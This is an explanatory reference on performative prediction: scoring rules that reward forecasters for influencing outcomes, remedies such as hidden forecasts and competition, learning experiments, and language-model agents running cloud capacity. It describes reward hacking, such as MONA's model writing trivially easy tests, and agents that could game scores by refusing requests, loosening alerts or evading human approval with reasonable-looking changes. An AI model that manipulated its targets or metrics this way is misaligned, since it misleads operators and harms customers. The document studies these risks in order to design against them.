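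Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where the best-scoring forecast is not self-consistent, meaning it does not match the outcome probabilities that result from making it. If the link between forecast and outcome is smooth and drawn at random from a suitable distribution, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is self-consistent is zero, leaving aside forecasts that give any outcome zero probability.

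For squared error and a yes-or-no question, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the actual chance is at most the strength of the effect multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. In the example, this limit is 0.2 × 26.7, or 5.3 points, and the gap is exactly that large. An effect of this strength can never produce a gap of more than 10 points. The best-scoring forecast in the example can also be at most 5.3 / (1 − 0.2), or 6.7 points, from the self-consistent forecast of 30%, and it is exactly that far away.

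Stronger effects can push the forecast to an extreme. In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Under the paper's formula for how readers react, announcing a run as certain leads to one 94.6% of the time. The expected penalty is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10% or 90%, so the AI would get its best score by overstating the danger and making a run very likely.

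### Changing the score

Other scoring rules can narrow the gap. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast when the chance is p, with higher scores being better. If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

forecast − actual chance = strength of effect × G′(p) / G″(p)

Here p is the forecast, G′ is the slope of G and G″ is its curvature. The slope measures how much the forecaster gains by shifting the chance of the outcome, and the curvature measures how much it loses by misstating that chance. For squared error, the ratio G′/G″ is p − 0.5, so the gap depends on the forecast's distance from 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues instead use rules in which G grows exponentially. If G(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K for every forecast, so with an effect of 0.2, setting K to 20 keeps the gap within one percentage point.

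The drawback is very uneven stakes. With K at 20, the rule penalizes the same small error about 22,000 times as much when the true chance is 75% as when it is 25%. A model trained under this rule might learn little about the lower probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with a similarly tight limit has stakes that vary exponentially. For questions with three or more possible answers, no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

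Narrowing the gap also doesn't stop the forecaster from preferring one honest forecast over another. This exponential rule gives higher scores to higher probabilities, so the forecaster would still forecast a 95% chance of a shortage. Replacing Kp with −Kp makes the rule favour 30% instead. An operator who knows which outcome is worse can choose between the two rules, but the forecaster would still be influencing the outcome, in the direction the operator prefers. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also constructs simple rules that avoid rewarding manipulation, within one particular model of how yes-or-no predictions affect the world.

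Boeken and colleagues correct the score for the outcome's unpredictability. If the same forecast f applies to n similar cases, and a share s of them end in a shortage, the penalty is

(s − f)² − s(1 − s) / (n − 1)

The subtraction allows for luck, since shortages will rarely occur in exactly 30% of cases even when 30% is an honest forecast. On average, the penalty equals (p − f)², so the forecasts of 95% and 30% both have an expected penalty of zero. The method removes the reward for causing shortages but doesn't reward the forecaster for avoiding them. It also needs repeated cases, which an autoscaler managing thousands of similar databases may have, but an agency forecasting the shortage of one drug probably doesn't.

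Oesterheld and colleagues also recommend ordinary retraining and similar methods, which don't favor predictable outcomes. But when several forecasts are self-consistent, the one the program reaches depends on where it starts, so a program that starts near 95% may stay there.

### Tracing the path from forecast to score

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to find these problems before choosing any numbers. The diagrams show an agent's decisions, its score and other quantities, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. An agent can have a reason to influence a quantity only if a chain of arrows leads from that quantity to the agent's score. It can influence the quantity only if another chain leads there from its decision.

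For a weather forecaster, arrows lead to the score from the forecast and from the weather, but none leads from the forecast to the weather. An autoscaler scored on its forecasts of processor load has a complete chain:

forecast → number of servers → processor load → score

If its score instead depends on forecasts of customer requests, the chain breaks, except when the servers are saturated.

The test is better at ruling out an incentive than at proving one. A complete chain means that influence would be worthwhile for some set of numbers, but the actual effect may be too weak or in the wrong direction.

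A diagram also doesn't settle what a trained model will do in a new setting. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a model trained on answers it could not affect will keep acting as if it has no influence. Hubinger and colleagues are less confident. Training on historical data neither rewards nor penalizes a model for using its influence. Experiments are needed to determine whether learning programs find ways to improve their scores by using it.

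### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes scoring a forecast only when nobody reads it. After the operator asks for a forecast, a random draw determines whether people will see it. Usually they do, and the forecaster gets a score of zero whatever happens. Occasionally nobody reads the forecast, and an automatic system scores it against the outcome. As Everitt and colleagues explain, the forecaster can then influence the outcome only when doing so cannot raise its score.

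The forecaster does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads the forecast, which can differ greatly from what happens when people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6 if nobody read the forecast, the network learned to forecast 6, and the profit was 7.8 when people read it. The self-consistent forecast, which would have matched the profit after being read, was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on the ones people read.

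That error would be welcome if the forecast were meant as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions, which lead people to prevent the predicted outcome.

Hiding the forecast fails if it reaches people another way. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against hiding one forecaster's answer and then asking a second forecaster the same question, because the first might then predict the effects of the second's answer. Hubinger and colleagues worry that other AI systems could work out what the hidden forecast would have been and act on it. They also consider asking only about the past, which no forecast can change. Testing an autoscaler by replaying recorded demand is similar.

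### What hidden forecasts would cost an autoscaler

In the MongoDB example, the load every Monday is 90% on M40 servers and 60% on M50. When the program was trained on all recorded loads, the servers were overloaded on about half of all Mondays. If the operator hides one forecast in ten from the planner, leaves the database on M40 in those weeks, and trains the program only on the loads from those weeks, the program will learn to forecast 90%. The planner will then use M50 on the other Mondays, and the servers will be overloaded on about five Mondays a year instead of 26. Forecasting queries instead of load would avoid those five as well.

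The method is slow when overloads are rare. If a database would be overloaded once a month without forecasts, and the operator hides 1% of them, the program will have one overload to learn from about every eight years. Hiding 10% would reduce the wait to about ten months, but the operator could have prevented every overload the program learns from. Combining data from 10,000 such databases would make learning faster, though hiding 1% of forecasts would then let about 1,200 overloads happen each year. The operator also can't hide forecasts only at quiet times, because the program would then get no scores for busy times.

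An operator who can't accept outages could run the service at full capacity whenever a forecast stays hidden. If the service normally averages 60 servers and has a maximum of 100, doing this in 5% of hours would add two servers to the average and about 3% to the bill. Data from those hours would show uncensored demand but not how heavily a smaller group of servers would have been loaded, so the program would need to forecast requests instead of processor load.

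*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids both drawbacks by confining the unread forecasts to the agent's planning model, so no real service has to go without a forecast. But the agent then depends on that model being right about what would have happened if a forecast had gone unread, and an autoscaler's records may contain few such cases to check it against.

### Making forecasters compete

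A forecaster can also predict what will happen under each possible decision. A forecast of "90% on M40 and 60% on M50" is correct whichever server the planner chooses, whereas no single figure was correct. Boeken and colleagues show that a correct forecast of this kind always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision.

When a company uses forecasts to choose between options, a forecaster can mislead it without penalty, because nobody learns what would have happened under the option not chosen. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm that can be adapted to choosing a server supplier. Suppose supplier A has a 50% chance of delivering on time and supplier B has a 25% chance. An honest forecaster leads the company to choose A and has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that A's chance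 is only 20%, the company chooses B. The forecaster's expected error falls to about 0.19, because its forecast for B is accurate and its false forecast for A is never scored.

The company could expose such claims by occasionally choosing at random, but it would have to be willing to choose even a terrible option. Hudson instead has two or more forecasters compete. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the others' average accuracy, so the scores always add up to zero. For each option, the company believes the most favourable forecast it receives.

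If one forecaster says 20% for supplier A and the other honestly says 50%, the company chooses A. The first has an expected error of 0.34 and the second 0.25, so the second comes out ahead by 0.09. If both say 20%, the company chooses B and neither gains, but either could have gained 0.09 by saying 50%. An easier prediction no longer helps a forecaster, because it helps the rival just as much. Hudson proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only those whose scores add up to zero can reward honesty and still let the company choose its preferred option.

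Hudson also trained neural networks in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes, deliberately letting them learn from their effect on the decision. Without competition, they became better at predicting the outcomes of chosen actions but worse at predicting outcomes across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With competition, both kinds of accuracy and the decision-maker's results improved. Competition also removed much of the manipulation that networks had already learned. The proofs assume that all forecasters have the same information, and Hudson has not yet tested the method on real data.

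### When the forecaster also sets the capacity

All these remedies assume that a forecaster influences the outcome only through its forecasts. An autoscaler that sets the number of servers can also influence it directly. For example, an agent might forecast the chance of an overload in the next hour and also control the number of servers. With the usual number, the chance is 30%. An overload costs the operator 100. Adding enough servers to rule out an overload costs 40, and removing enough to guarantee one saves 10.

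| Agent's choice | Its forecast | Expected squared error | Lead over a rival who forecasts 30% | Operator's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the usual servers | 30% | 0.21 | 0 | 30 |
| Add servers | 0% | 0 | 0.09 | 40 |
| Remove servers | 100% | 0 | 0.49 | 90 |

Squared error rewards the agent equally for wasting money on servers and for causing an overload. Hiding its forecast doesn't help, because the agent can still remove the servers. Asking for a forecast for each number of servers doesn't help either, because the agent can answer honestly and then choose the number that makes the outcome certain. Correcting for unpredictability makes the expected penalty zero in all three rows, so the agent has no reason either to cause an overload or to avoid one.

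Competition makes this problem worse because the agent gains most by causing the overload, which makes its rival's forecast as wrong as possible. A rival that expected this could forecast an overload too, but the agent would then gain by preventing it. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) studied the same danger in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. For example, a company's market on whether a product will launch successfully could reward an employee for sabotaging the launch. The researchers worked out which proper scoring rules avoid rewarding harmful actions and found that using these rules means overpaying the forecasters.

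Scoring the agent on the operator's costs favours the right choice, which is to keep the usual servers. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a related case in which an expert both recommends an action and predicts its result. Boeken and colleagues show that the operator can add a small bonus for accuracy, as long as it is smaller than the difference in value between any two actions. In the table, the smallest difference is 10, so a bonus of up to 10 for a perfect forecast can't make a worse choice score higher than a better one.

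Hudson objects that people often struggle to specify what they value, and Hubinger and colleagues add that rewarding good outcomes amounts to building an agent instead of a predictor. The second objection matters less for an autoscaler, which is already an agent. The first still applies, because operators know what servers cost but may have to guess the cost of an overload. If an overload actually costs 200, keeping the usual servers costs 60 on average, and adding servers would have been better.

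An operator that still wants to score accuracy can hide the forecast and let another program control the servers on the same randomly chosen occasions. The agent then can't influence the outcome through its forecast or its control of the servers, provided its earlier decisions no longer affect the outcome. An agent that had kept the service short of servers might leave a queue of unanswered requests, which would make an overload easy to predict. The other program would need to run the service until the queue cleared. In a warehouse where deliveries take four weeks, it would have to take over the ordering for at least a month before the forecast being scored.

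## Experiments in which learners change their own prediction target

In the earlier server example, whether a program found the forecast with the lowest expected error depended on how it learned. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests to find out which training methods lead learners to raise their scores by changing the outcomes they predict. Their learners were simple even for 2020, and some adjusted only one or two numbers. The results are therefore evidence about training methods, but only weak evidence about what a current language model would do.

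### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would raise the learner's score. The incentive is "revealed" to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is "hidden". A learner "pursues" the incentive if it behaves that way.

Suppose a news site scores its recommendation program on how well it predicts readers' clicks. Some readers are harder to predict than others, so driving them away would raise the score, which creates an incentive to do so. If training rewards only the accuracy of each prediction when it is made, the program gets no credit for changing who visits next month, and the incentive stays hidden. But if the site runs twenty versions and keeps whichever is most accurate after a month, it is more likely to keep one that has driven away unpredictable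 readers, so the selection reveals the incentive. The version it keeps may still not drive those readers away, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles put them off.

An operator can often work out on paper whether an incentive is present, and can watch for the behaviour it encourages. It is harder to show that an incentive is hidden from the learner, because a learner that ignores it may only have lacked time, capacity or luck. Krueger and colleagues therefore made their tests so simple that they would expect a learner to pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these "unit tests", after the short checks programmers run on one piece of code at a time.

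### A bad forecast that makes the next one easier

In the first test, the learner forecasts two random numbers, X and Y, at every step. Both average zero and the learner has no other information, so zero is the best forecast for each. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for Y, X will be exactly zero on the next step.

The table gives the expected squared errors if X and Y normally have a variance of 1.

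| Forecast for Y | Error on X | Error on Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 on every step | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.6 for the first time | 1 | 1.36 | 2.36 |
| 0.6 on every later step | 0 | 1.36 | 1.36 |

A learner can reduce its overall error by about a third by always forecasting 0.6 for Y, even though that forecast is wrong. A learner passes the test if it forecasts about zero for Y anyway.

Ordinary training adjusts the forecasts slightly after each step to reduce the error on that step. The forecast for Y doesn't affect X until the next step, so the adjustments only move the Y forecast towards zero.

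The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| It defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| It cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now and lowers the next reward by 1, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it passes the test if it defects. Cooperating fails because it means giving up reward now to create an easier situation later, which the training was supposed to rule out.

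Learners with ordinary training passed both tests, with almost no exceptions.

### Selection by past score

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop, a second process that selects among learners while they train. They used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it scores each learner on the latest step and replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. It also randomly changes settings such as how fast each one learns.

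The score and each learner's update rule stayed the same, but learners in large populations now often failed both tests. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between selections. A larger population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to forecast above 0.5 for Y, and more frequent selection gives the outer loop more opportunities to copy it.

One reason for the failures is that the outer loop works over a longer period than the learners do. Suppose it scores the learners on every tenth step. A learner that has forecast 0.6 for Y all along has an easy X on the tenth step because of its forecast on the ninth. Its own training would count the 0.6 as a mistake, but the outer loop compares total errors on the tenth step, where this learner's total is 1.36 against the usual 2. To check this explanation, the researchers replaced the copying with an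 outer loop that adjusted the agent to raise its total reward over the interval. In the prisoner's dilemma, this version led to cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step.

Population-based training also failed with an interval of one step, even though it could not then compare rewards over a longer period. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between a learner's current and previous moves. Because learners change gradually, one that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and its current reward comes from that earlier move. Selection on the current reward alone can therefore favour cooperators.

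The researchers used Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method, to test the correlation without an outer loop. Their agent kept an average of the rewards for each action. It usually took the action with the higher average, but one time in ten it picked at random. If each action followed cooperation as often as defection, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But an agent that tends to repeat itself mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and mostly defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. The two averages can then stay close together, and the agent keeps cooperating.

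The agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in their main results. In the full set of 30 runs, which includes those five, 10 failed. The researchers set the starting state of all 30 by hand, giving the agent a made-up memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that memory, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment shows that correlation alone can be enough, but it doesn't suggest that this is common.

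### A simulated news site

The researchers also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article each reader will click and uses the prediction to choose which article to show at the top. Showing an article always increases that type of reader's interest in similar articles. Readers who like the top article also become more likely to return, relative to the others.

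The site's readers therefore change whichever training method is used. After a few hundred steps, nearly all usually belong to a single type. Krueger and colleagues tested whether selection would speed up this change or make it larger. They ran 20 recommenders at a time, with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate ones every ten steps. With selection, accuracy rose faster, the mix of readers and their interests changed faster, and the interests changed more in total.

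Better predictions could explain part of this, since a more accurate recommender shows people more of what they like. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Those under selection had changed their readers more than the others had when accuracy was above about 60%, but less when it was below. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive once selection reveals it.

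The 60% threshold is hard to interpret because a recommender's accuracy is partly a result of its audience narrowing. A site with one type of reader left is easy to predict, so a recommender may get above 60% only after the other types have left. The figure is also specific to this simulation and isn't a general level at which forecasting programs become risky. The broader pattern held only when the mix of readers started out roughly even and changed faster than the readers' interests did.

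### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called "context swapping", which leaves the score unchanged. Each learner starts in its own copy of the environment, and after every step all the learners move to the next copy.

In the first test, a learner that forecasts 0.6 for Y still removes the randomness from X, but a different learner benefits. If the other learners are honest, the one that forecasts 0.6 has an expected error of 2.36, because X is still random in the copies it enters. The learner that follows it has an error of 1. The outer loop ranks learners against one another, so forecasting 0.6 now puts a learner at a disadvantage to the one that follows it.

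This works only if there are more learners than steps in the interval. Otherwise, before the next selection, a learner returns to a copy it has already altered. The copies also must not affect one another.

Rotation reduced the unwanted behaviour in both tests to nearly the level seen under ordinary training, and no Q-learning run failed when it was used. Rotation was least effective in small populations with frequent selection. With ten learners and selection after every step, agents in the prisoner's dilemma still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

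Rotation removes only each learner's reward for changing the next step, not its ability to do so. The behaviour largely disappeared under rotation, so the reward probably caused it.

Rotation failed on the simulated news site. Under selection, it had little effect on how fast or how far the readers changed, and without selection it mainly made the recommenders learn less well. The 20 copies of the site started with the same readers, but each copy's readers then developed differently, so a recommender that had learned what one audience clicked on was soon making predictions for another. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't suit environments that drift apart. The limitation is awkward because environments drift apart most when the learners strongly influence them.

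### Could rotation work for autoscalers?

Selection by past score is common in capacity planning, but it reveals an incentive to change the data only if each candidate is scored on data it helped to produce. Autopilot mostly avoids scoring models this way, because it compares all of a job's models against the same usage record. If a cloud company instead ran several versions of an autoscaler, each on its own group of databases, it could regularly replace the least accurate forecasters with copies of the most accurate. A version that happened to leave a lot of spare capacity might then have steadier processor loads in the following hours, which are easier to forecast, and the company would copy it.

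The company would need at least 25 versions and 25 groups of databases to rotate the versions every hour and select once a day, or at least 169 of each to select once a week. It could rotate less often, but each version would then have longer to benefit from its own changes.

Even hourly rotation would miss effects that arrive within the hour. If a version forecasts the next hour's processor load and also launches the servers that determine that load, it benefits before the next rotation. In the 2020 tests, the benefit always came one step later. Forecasting customer requests instead of processor load would deal with most of the immediate effect, and rotation could then deal with some of the rest.

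The groups would also have to be independent. If they share a pool of spare servers, a version that takes more than it needs could leave the others short. The others' loads might then become harder to forecast, which would raise the rank of the version that took too many.

The groups would probably stay more alike than the simulated audiences did. If the company assigned 10,000 databases to 25 groups at random, each group would have 400, with a similar mix of busy and quiet ones. Customers cause most changes in demand, whichever version is running. A version that reads each database's recent history should also forecast better after a move to another group than one that has memorised a particular group.

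A company that compares three versions once a quarter faces less risk, because the failures in the tests required large populations and short intervals. It could still pick a version that happened to raise its own score. Replaying the same record of requests for every version, if the company can do so, is simpler than rotation and removes the same reward, as long as the requests don't depend on which version was running.

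### People who adapt to a prediction

A forecaster can also become more accurate without learning anything, if the people whose behavior it predicts adapt. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) studied this with a game based on Newcomb's paradox. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI has predicted that the player will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that the player will take both. The contents are fixed before the player chooses, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only Box B.

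In the last of the four studies, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction and the result after each one. There was no real predictor. The supposed AI always predicted "both boxes" for 101 players and "only Box B" for the other 100. Although these predictions never changed, their overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%.

The rise in two-box choices came from the players who the AI always predicted would take both boxes. They kept finding Box B empty, and more of them began to take the $1 as well. By the last round, only 30.6% still chose Box B alone. Choices in the other group hardly changed.

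Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the players' faith in AI may have had little to do with the rise. The prediction decided what was in Box B, and a player who repeatedly found it empty had good reason to take the other box too. Believing that an AI has made a prediction does seem to affect the first choice. In an earlier study of 601 people, 42–45% took only Box B when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with about 15% when they believed the contents were random.

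Selection by accuracy could favor the rule under which players earn less. In the last round, the rule that always predicted "both boxes" was right about 69% of the time, and the rule that always predicted "only Box B" about 49%. An outer loop that copied the more accurate rule would keep "both boxes", under which players could earn at most $1 a round, rather than "only Box B", under which they earned $3 or $4. Neither rule can learn, so the incentive would be revealed only to the outer loop.

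### Tests with language models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers don't appear to have repeated the first test with a current language model, which would mean scoring the model on its forecasts of an outside quantity it can also change. In the closest experiments, a model predicts its own behaviour or helps write the questions it is scored on.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, trained four language models on records of their own answers. Each model saw a set of example questions and learned to predict how often it would answer yes to similar questions. The models got better at this, but the training also changed how they answered. Llama 3.3 70B changed the most, and its predictions partly described how it had answered before training. Blandfort and Pawar call this a "fixed-point problem". Each round of training changes the prediction target, as it does for the forecasts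 at the start of this reference that are retrained on the last outcome.

Three of the four models also became easier to predict on a test of bias in decisions about people. They began to behave more like other language models, so the average behaviour of those other models predicted theirs more accurately. For Llama, this accounted for more than half of the apparent improvement in self-prediction. The change was a side effect, like the lower processor load after an autoscaler adds servers. Training did not reward it, because the correct answers came from a fixed record of past behaviour.

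In another experiment, changing the target did earn a reward. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked a model, mainly the small Llama 3.1 8B, to describe how it handles certain kinds of request. They then gave it such requests and rewarded it when its description and behaviour matched. The model could earn the reward by describing itself more accurately, which corresponds to learning in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's formula, or by behaving more as it had described, which corresponds to steering.

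Pres and colleagues could update Llama's descriptions of its behaviour, the behaviour itself, or both. When they updated only the descriptions, these became much more accurate. Another model used them to write requests that Llama should refuse, and Llama refused 92% of them, up from 36%. When they updated only the behaviour, the share of harmful test requests that succeeded fell from 15% to 0.5%. When they updated both, it fell to 3.5%, so the model was changing what it did as well as what it said about itself. This shows that a language model can learn to move its own prediction target when training rewards a match between the two. It wasn't manipulation, because the researchers wanted the behaviour to change.

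The reward also had easy but unwanted solutions. A model is perfectly consistent if it describes itself as refusing every request and then does so. Models also often drifted towards describing their principle as "be safe", which is too vague to be wrong. Pres and colleagues had to add a penalty for needless refusals and ask for more specific descriptions. When they trained only the descriptions or only the behaviour, they also penalised drift in the other. An operator could similarly update an agent's forecasts while keeping its actions close to those of an earlier version.

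The nearest parallel to the first unit test is an experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward if the tests were valid and correct, and another based on how many of them its code passed. Neither reward depended on whether the tests covered the whole problem.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credited the test-writing step with the later reward, so the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, in some cases with the same answer for every test. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. Farquhar and colleagues then trained the model with the same rewards but credited each step only with its own reward. This model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code. As in the first unit test, the model could make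 a later task easier, and it learned to do so only when training credited it for the result.

The setting was artificial because the researchers told the model it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. Their remedy also relies on a short horizon, which an outer loop made ineffective in 2020. If a developer trained many versions this way and kept the one with the highest total reward, the selection could favour easy tests again.

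## Language-model agents as capacity planners

The language models in those experiments could change only their own answers or the questions they had to solve, but agents that help run cloud services can change servers, settings and code that customers depend on. Some of these changes affect how many requests a service accepts or records. An agent may therefore be able to influence the quantity it forecasts, even if it forecasts requests instead of processor load.

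### What current agents can do

In *ORACL*, Bai, Islam and colleagues (2026) let a language model set the capacity of a small cluster. In *KubeIntellect*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini (2025) built a chat assistant that can carry out almost any operation in a Kubernetes cluster. Both are research prototypes, but three other systems are in production. Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent and runs it on its own services. AWS sells a similar product, AWS Ops Agent. Meta (2026) uses its own agents to make its software more efficient.

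| System | Status | Source of load forecast | What it can change | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORACL | Research prototype | A separate program | Copies of each service, processors, memory | Nobody, but simple rules block unsafe changes |
| KubeIntellect | Research prototype | None | Almost anything in the cluster | The user, when a step is unclear or risky |
| Meta's efficiency agents | In production | Not described | Program code | Engineers |
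| Azure SRE Agent | In production | Not described | Most things its permissions allow | A person or nobody, depending on the mode |
| AWS Ops Agent | In production | Not described | Whatever the customer has allowed | A person |

ORACL's language model reads response times, request rates, processor and memory use, and a description of which services call one another. A separate program forecasts the load, because Bai and colleagues consider forecasting difficult for general-purpose language models. The language model looks for the cause of any problem and predicts what would happen if a service had different resources. ORACL then makes the changes that the model predicts will help.

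Bai and colleagues tested ORACL on two demonstration applications. On the smaller one, with only a day of training data, its average response time was 162 milliseconds after the first test period, compared with 206–269 milliseconds for three other autoscalers. On the larger one, where the other methods had trained fully, ORACL handled about 2% fewer requests per second than the best of them. The tests did not compare the cost of the capacity used. The language model sometimes took too long to decide, which caused brief stalls.

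The model's actions have little effect on how many requests arrive, but they do affect whether its predictions about its own changes come true. An optional training method scores each of these predictions 1 if it matches the result and 0 otherwise. (Bai and colleagues call this score a loss, but it makes sense only as a reward.) If adding one server has a 70% chance of fixing a slow service and adding ten has a 99% chance, a model that predicts success will be right more often if it adds ten. The autoscaling tests didn't use this training method, so they can't show whether the model would learn to add too many servers.

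KubeIntellect acts on user requests, not on load forecasts. It can read logs, scale or restart services, delete resources, and write a new tool when it lacks one. In a test with 200 requests, it needed new tools for 77 and produced 63, a success rate of 82%. Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini report 93%, but that is the share of all 200 requests that didn't end in a failed attempt to make a tool. Users had to clarify 40 requests at the start, and another 118 steps led to a request for clarification or approval.

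When an update makes software slower, one of Meta's agents writes a code fix and sends it for review to the engineer who made the update. Meta says its wider efficiency programme has recovered hundreds of megawatts of power, but doesn't say how much of this came from the agents. It also mentions capacity planning agents without explaining what they forecast or control.

Azure SRE Agent has broader powers. According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, it can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its permissions allow, except deletions and commands for the service that stores passwords and keys. Microsoft lists scaling resources "for expected load" as one use but doesn't explain how the agent would estimate that load. Microsoft also says the agent can automate scaling as a repeatable task. The agent has read-only access by default until the customer grants it permission to make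 changes.

Microsoft's agent for Azure infrastructure needs a person to approve each change in Review mode but makes changes without asking in Autonomous mode. Microsoft's *Run modes* recommends Review mode for incidents in production, but incident plans and scheduled tasks use Autonomous mode by default. Microsoft reports that it has more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services and that they have mitigated over 35,000 incidents. It doesn't say how many of the fixes involved capacity or how often a person approved them.

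AWS Ops Agent proposes a specific change and the steps to undo it, and AWS says "nothing runs until you approve". This ability is recent, as AWS's *Document history* lists a guide to such actions in August 2026 and another to multi-stage repair plans in December.

### Powers over demand and its record

It made sense for MongoDB's prototype to forecast requests because it controlled only the size of the servers. If an agent can also limit requests, its decisions can affect its score by another route:

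forecast → request limit → accepted requests → score

Other settings have similar effects.

| What the agent controls | How it can affect demand or the record |
|---|---|
| Request limits | Turning requests away lowers the number accepted |
| Retry rules | Fewer retries lower the number of attempts, even if just as many people want an answer |
| Job schedules | Moving background work to another hour moves its load |
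| Prices | A higher price at busy times can reduce or delay demand |
| Alert thresholds | A higher threshold produces fewer alerts for the same problems |
| Log sampling | Recording only some events makes activity look lower unless someone corrects for it |

Many of these changes are useful. If an agent moves a report from 9 a.m. to 3 a.m., the load becomes steadier and easier to forecast, which would please most operators. By contrast, raising an alert threshold to reduce the number of alerts leaves customers with the same problems.

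Some agents already handle these settings. AWS says its agent may recommend raising request limits, or changing an alarm so that it goes off after 3 failures in 5 minutes instead of 15 in 20. Both changes are in the harmless direction, since the first admits more requests and the second detects problems sooner. But an agent that can make them may also be able to lower the limits or delay the alarm. Meta's agents can reduce the cost of logging by increasing sampling, which is harmless if nobody relies on those logs to count demand.

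Alert counts are an especially risky way to judge an agent that can edit the alerts. Microsoft reports that one customer, Ecolab, went from 30–40 performance alerts a day to fewer than 10 after adopting Azure SRE Agent. Nothing suggests that the agent made the alerts less sensitive, but doing so would also lower the count, so an operator would need to check response times or failed requests to confirm a real improvement.

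Human approval may not catch a harmful pattern if each change looks reasonable. For example, lowering a request limit is a normal response to overload, and Amazon's engineers took a similar step when they limited incoming work during the October 2025 outage. Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then automate the ones they consistently approve. A customer who followed this advice might let the agent lower request limits automatically without noticing how many people the service was turning away.

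Permissions offer firmer protection. Microsoft lets customers restrict an agent to specific actions, so an operator could allow it to add servers but not to edit request limits or alerts. The system also logs every command the agent runs, what triggered it and the result. An operator could use these records to count how often the agent had lowered a limit, even if each decision had seemed sensible on its own.

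### An agent that refuses requests

In a hypothetical example, a service receives 800, 1,000 or 1,200 requests per second, each equally likely in any hour, and one server can handle 100. The operator gives the agent one penalty point for each server and one for every 100 requests by which its forecast differs from the number accepted. The agent also sets the limit on how many requests the service accepts.

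| Agent's choice | Servers | Average forecast penalty | Total penalty | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1,000, no limit | 12 | 1.3 | 13.3 | 0% |
| Forecast 1,000, limit 1,000 | 10 | 0.7 | 10.7 | 7% |
| Forecast 800, limit 800 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 20% |
| Forecast 0, limit 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A forecast of 800 requests is always correct if the service refuses every request above 800. The agent does even better by forecasting zero and refusing every request, just as the shop in the earlier example could get a perfect accuracy score by ordering nothing. Unlike the shop, the service can count the customers it turns away, because their requests still arrive.

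The operator could therefore compare the forecast with all requests that arrive, counting a retried request only once. A forecast of 800 would then have an average penalty of 2, more than the 1.3 for a forecast of 1,000. Refusing requests would no longer improve accuracy, but it would still require fewer servers, so the total penalty would be 10 with a limit of 800, compared with 13.3 for serving everyone.

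The score also needs a penalty for refusals. If it deducts 5 points for every 100 refused requests, the four choices in the table have total penalties of 13.3, 14.7, 20 and 60, so the agent does best by serving everyone. Any deduction above 3 points would have the same effect, because the twelfth server prevents refusals only a third of the time.

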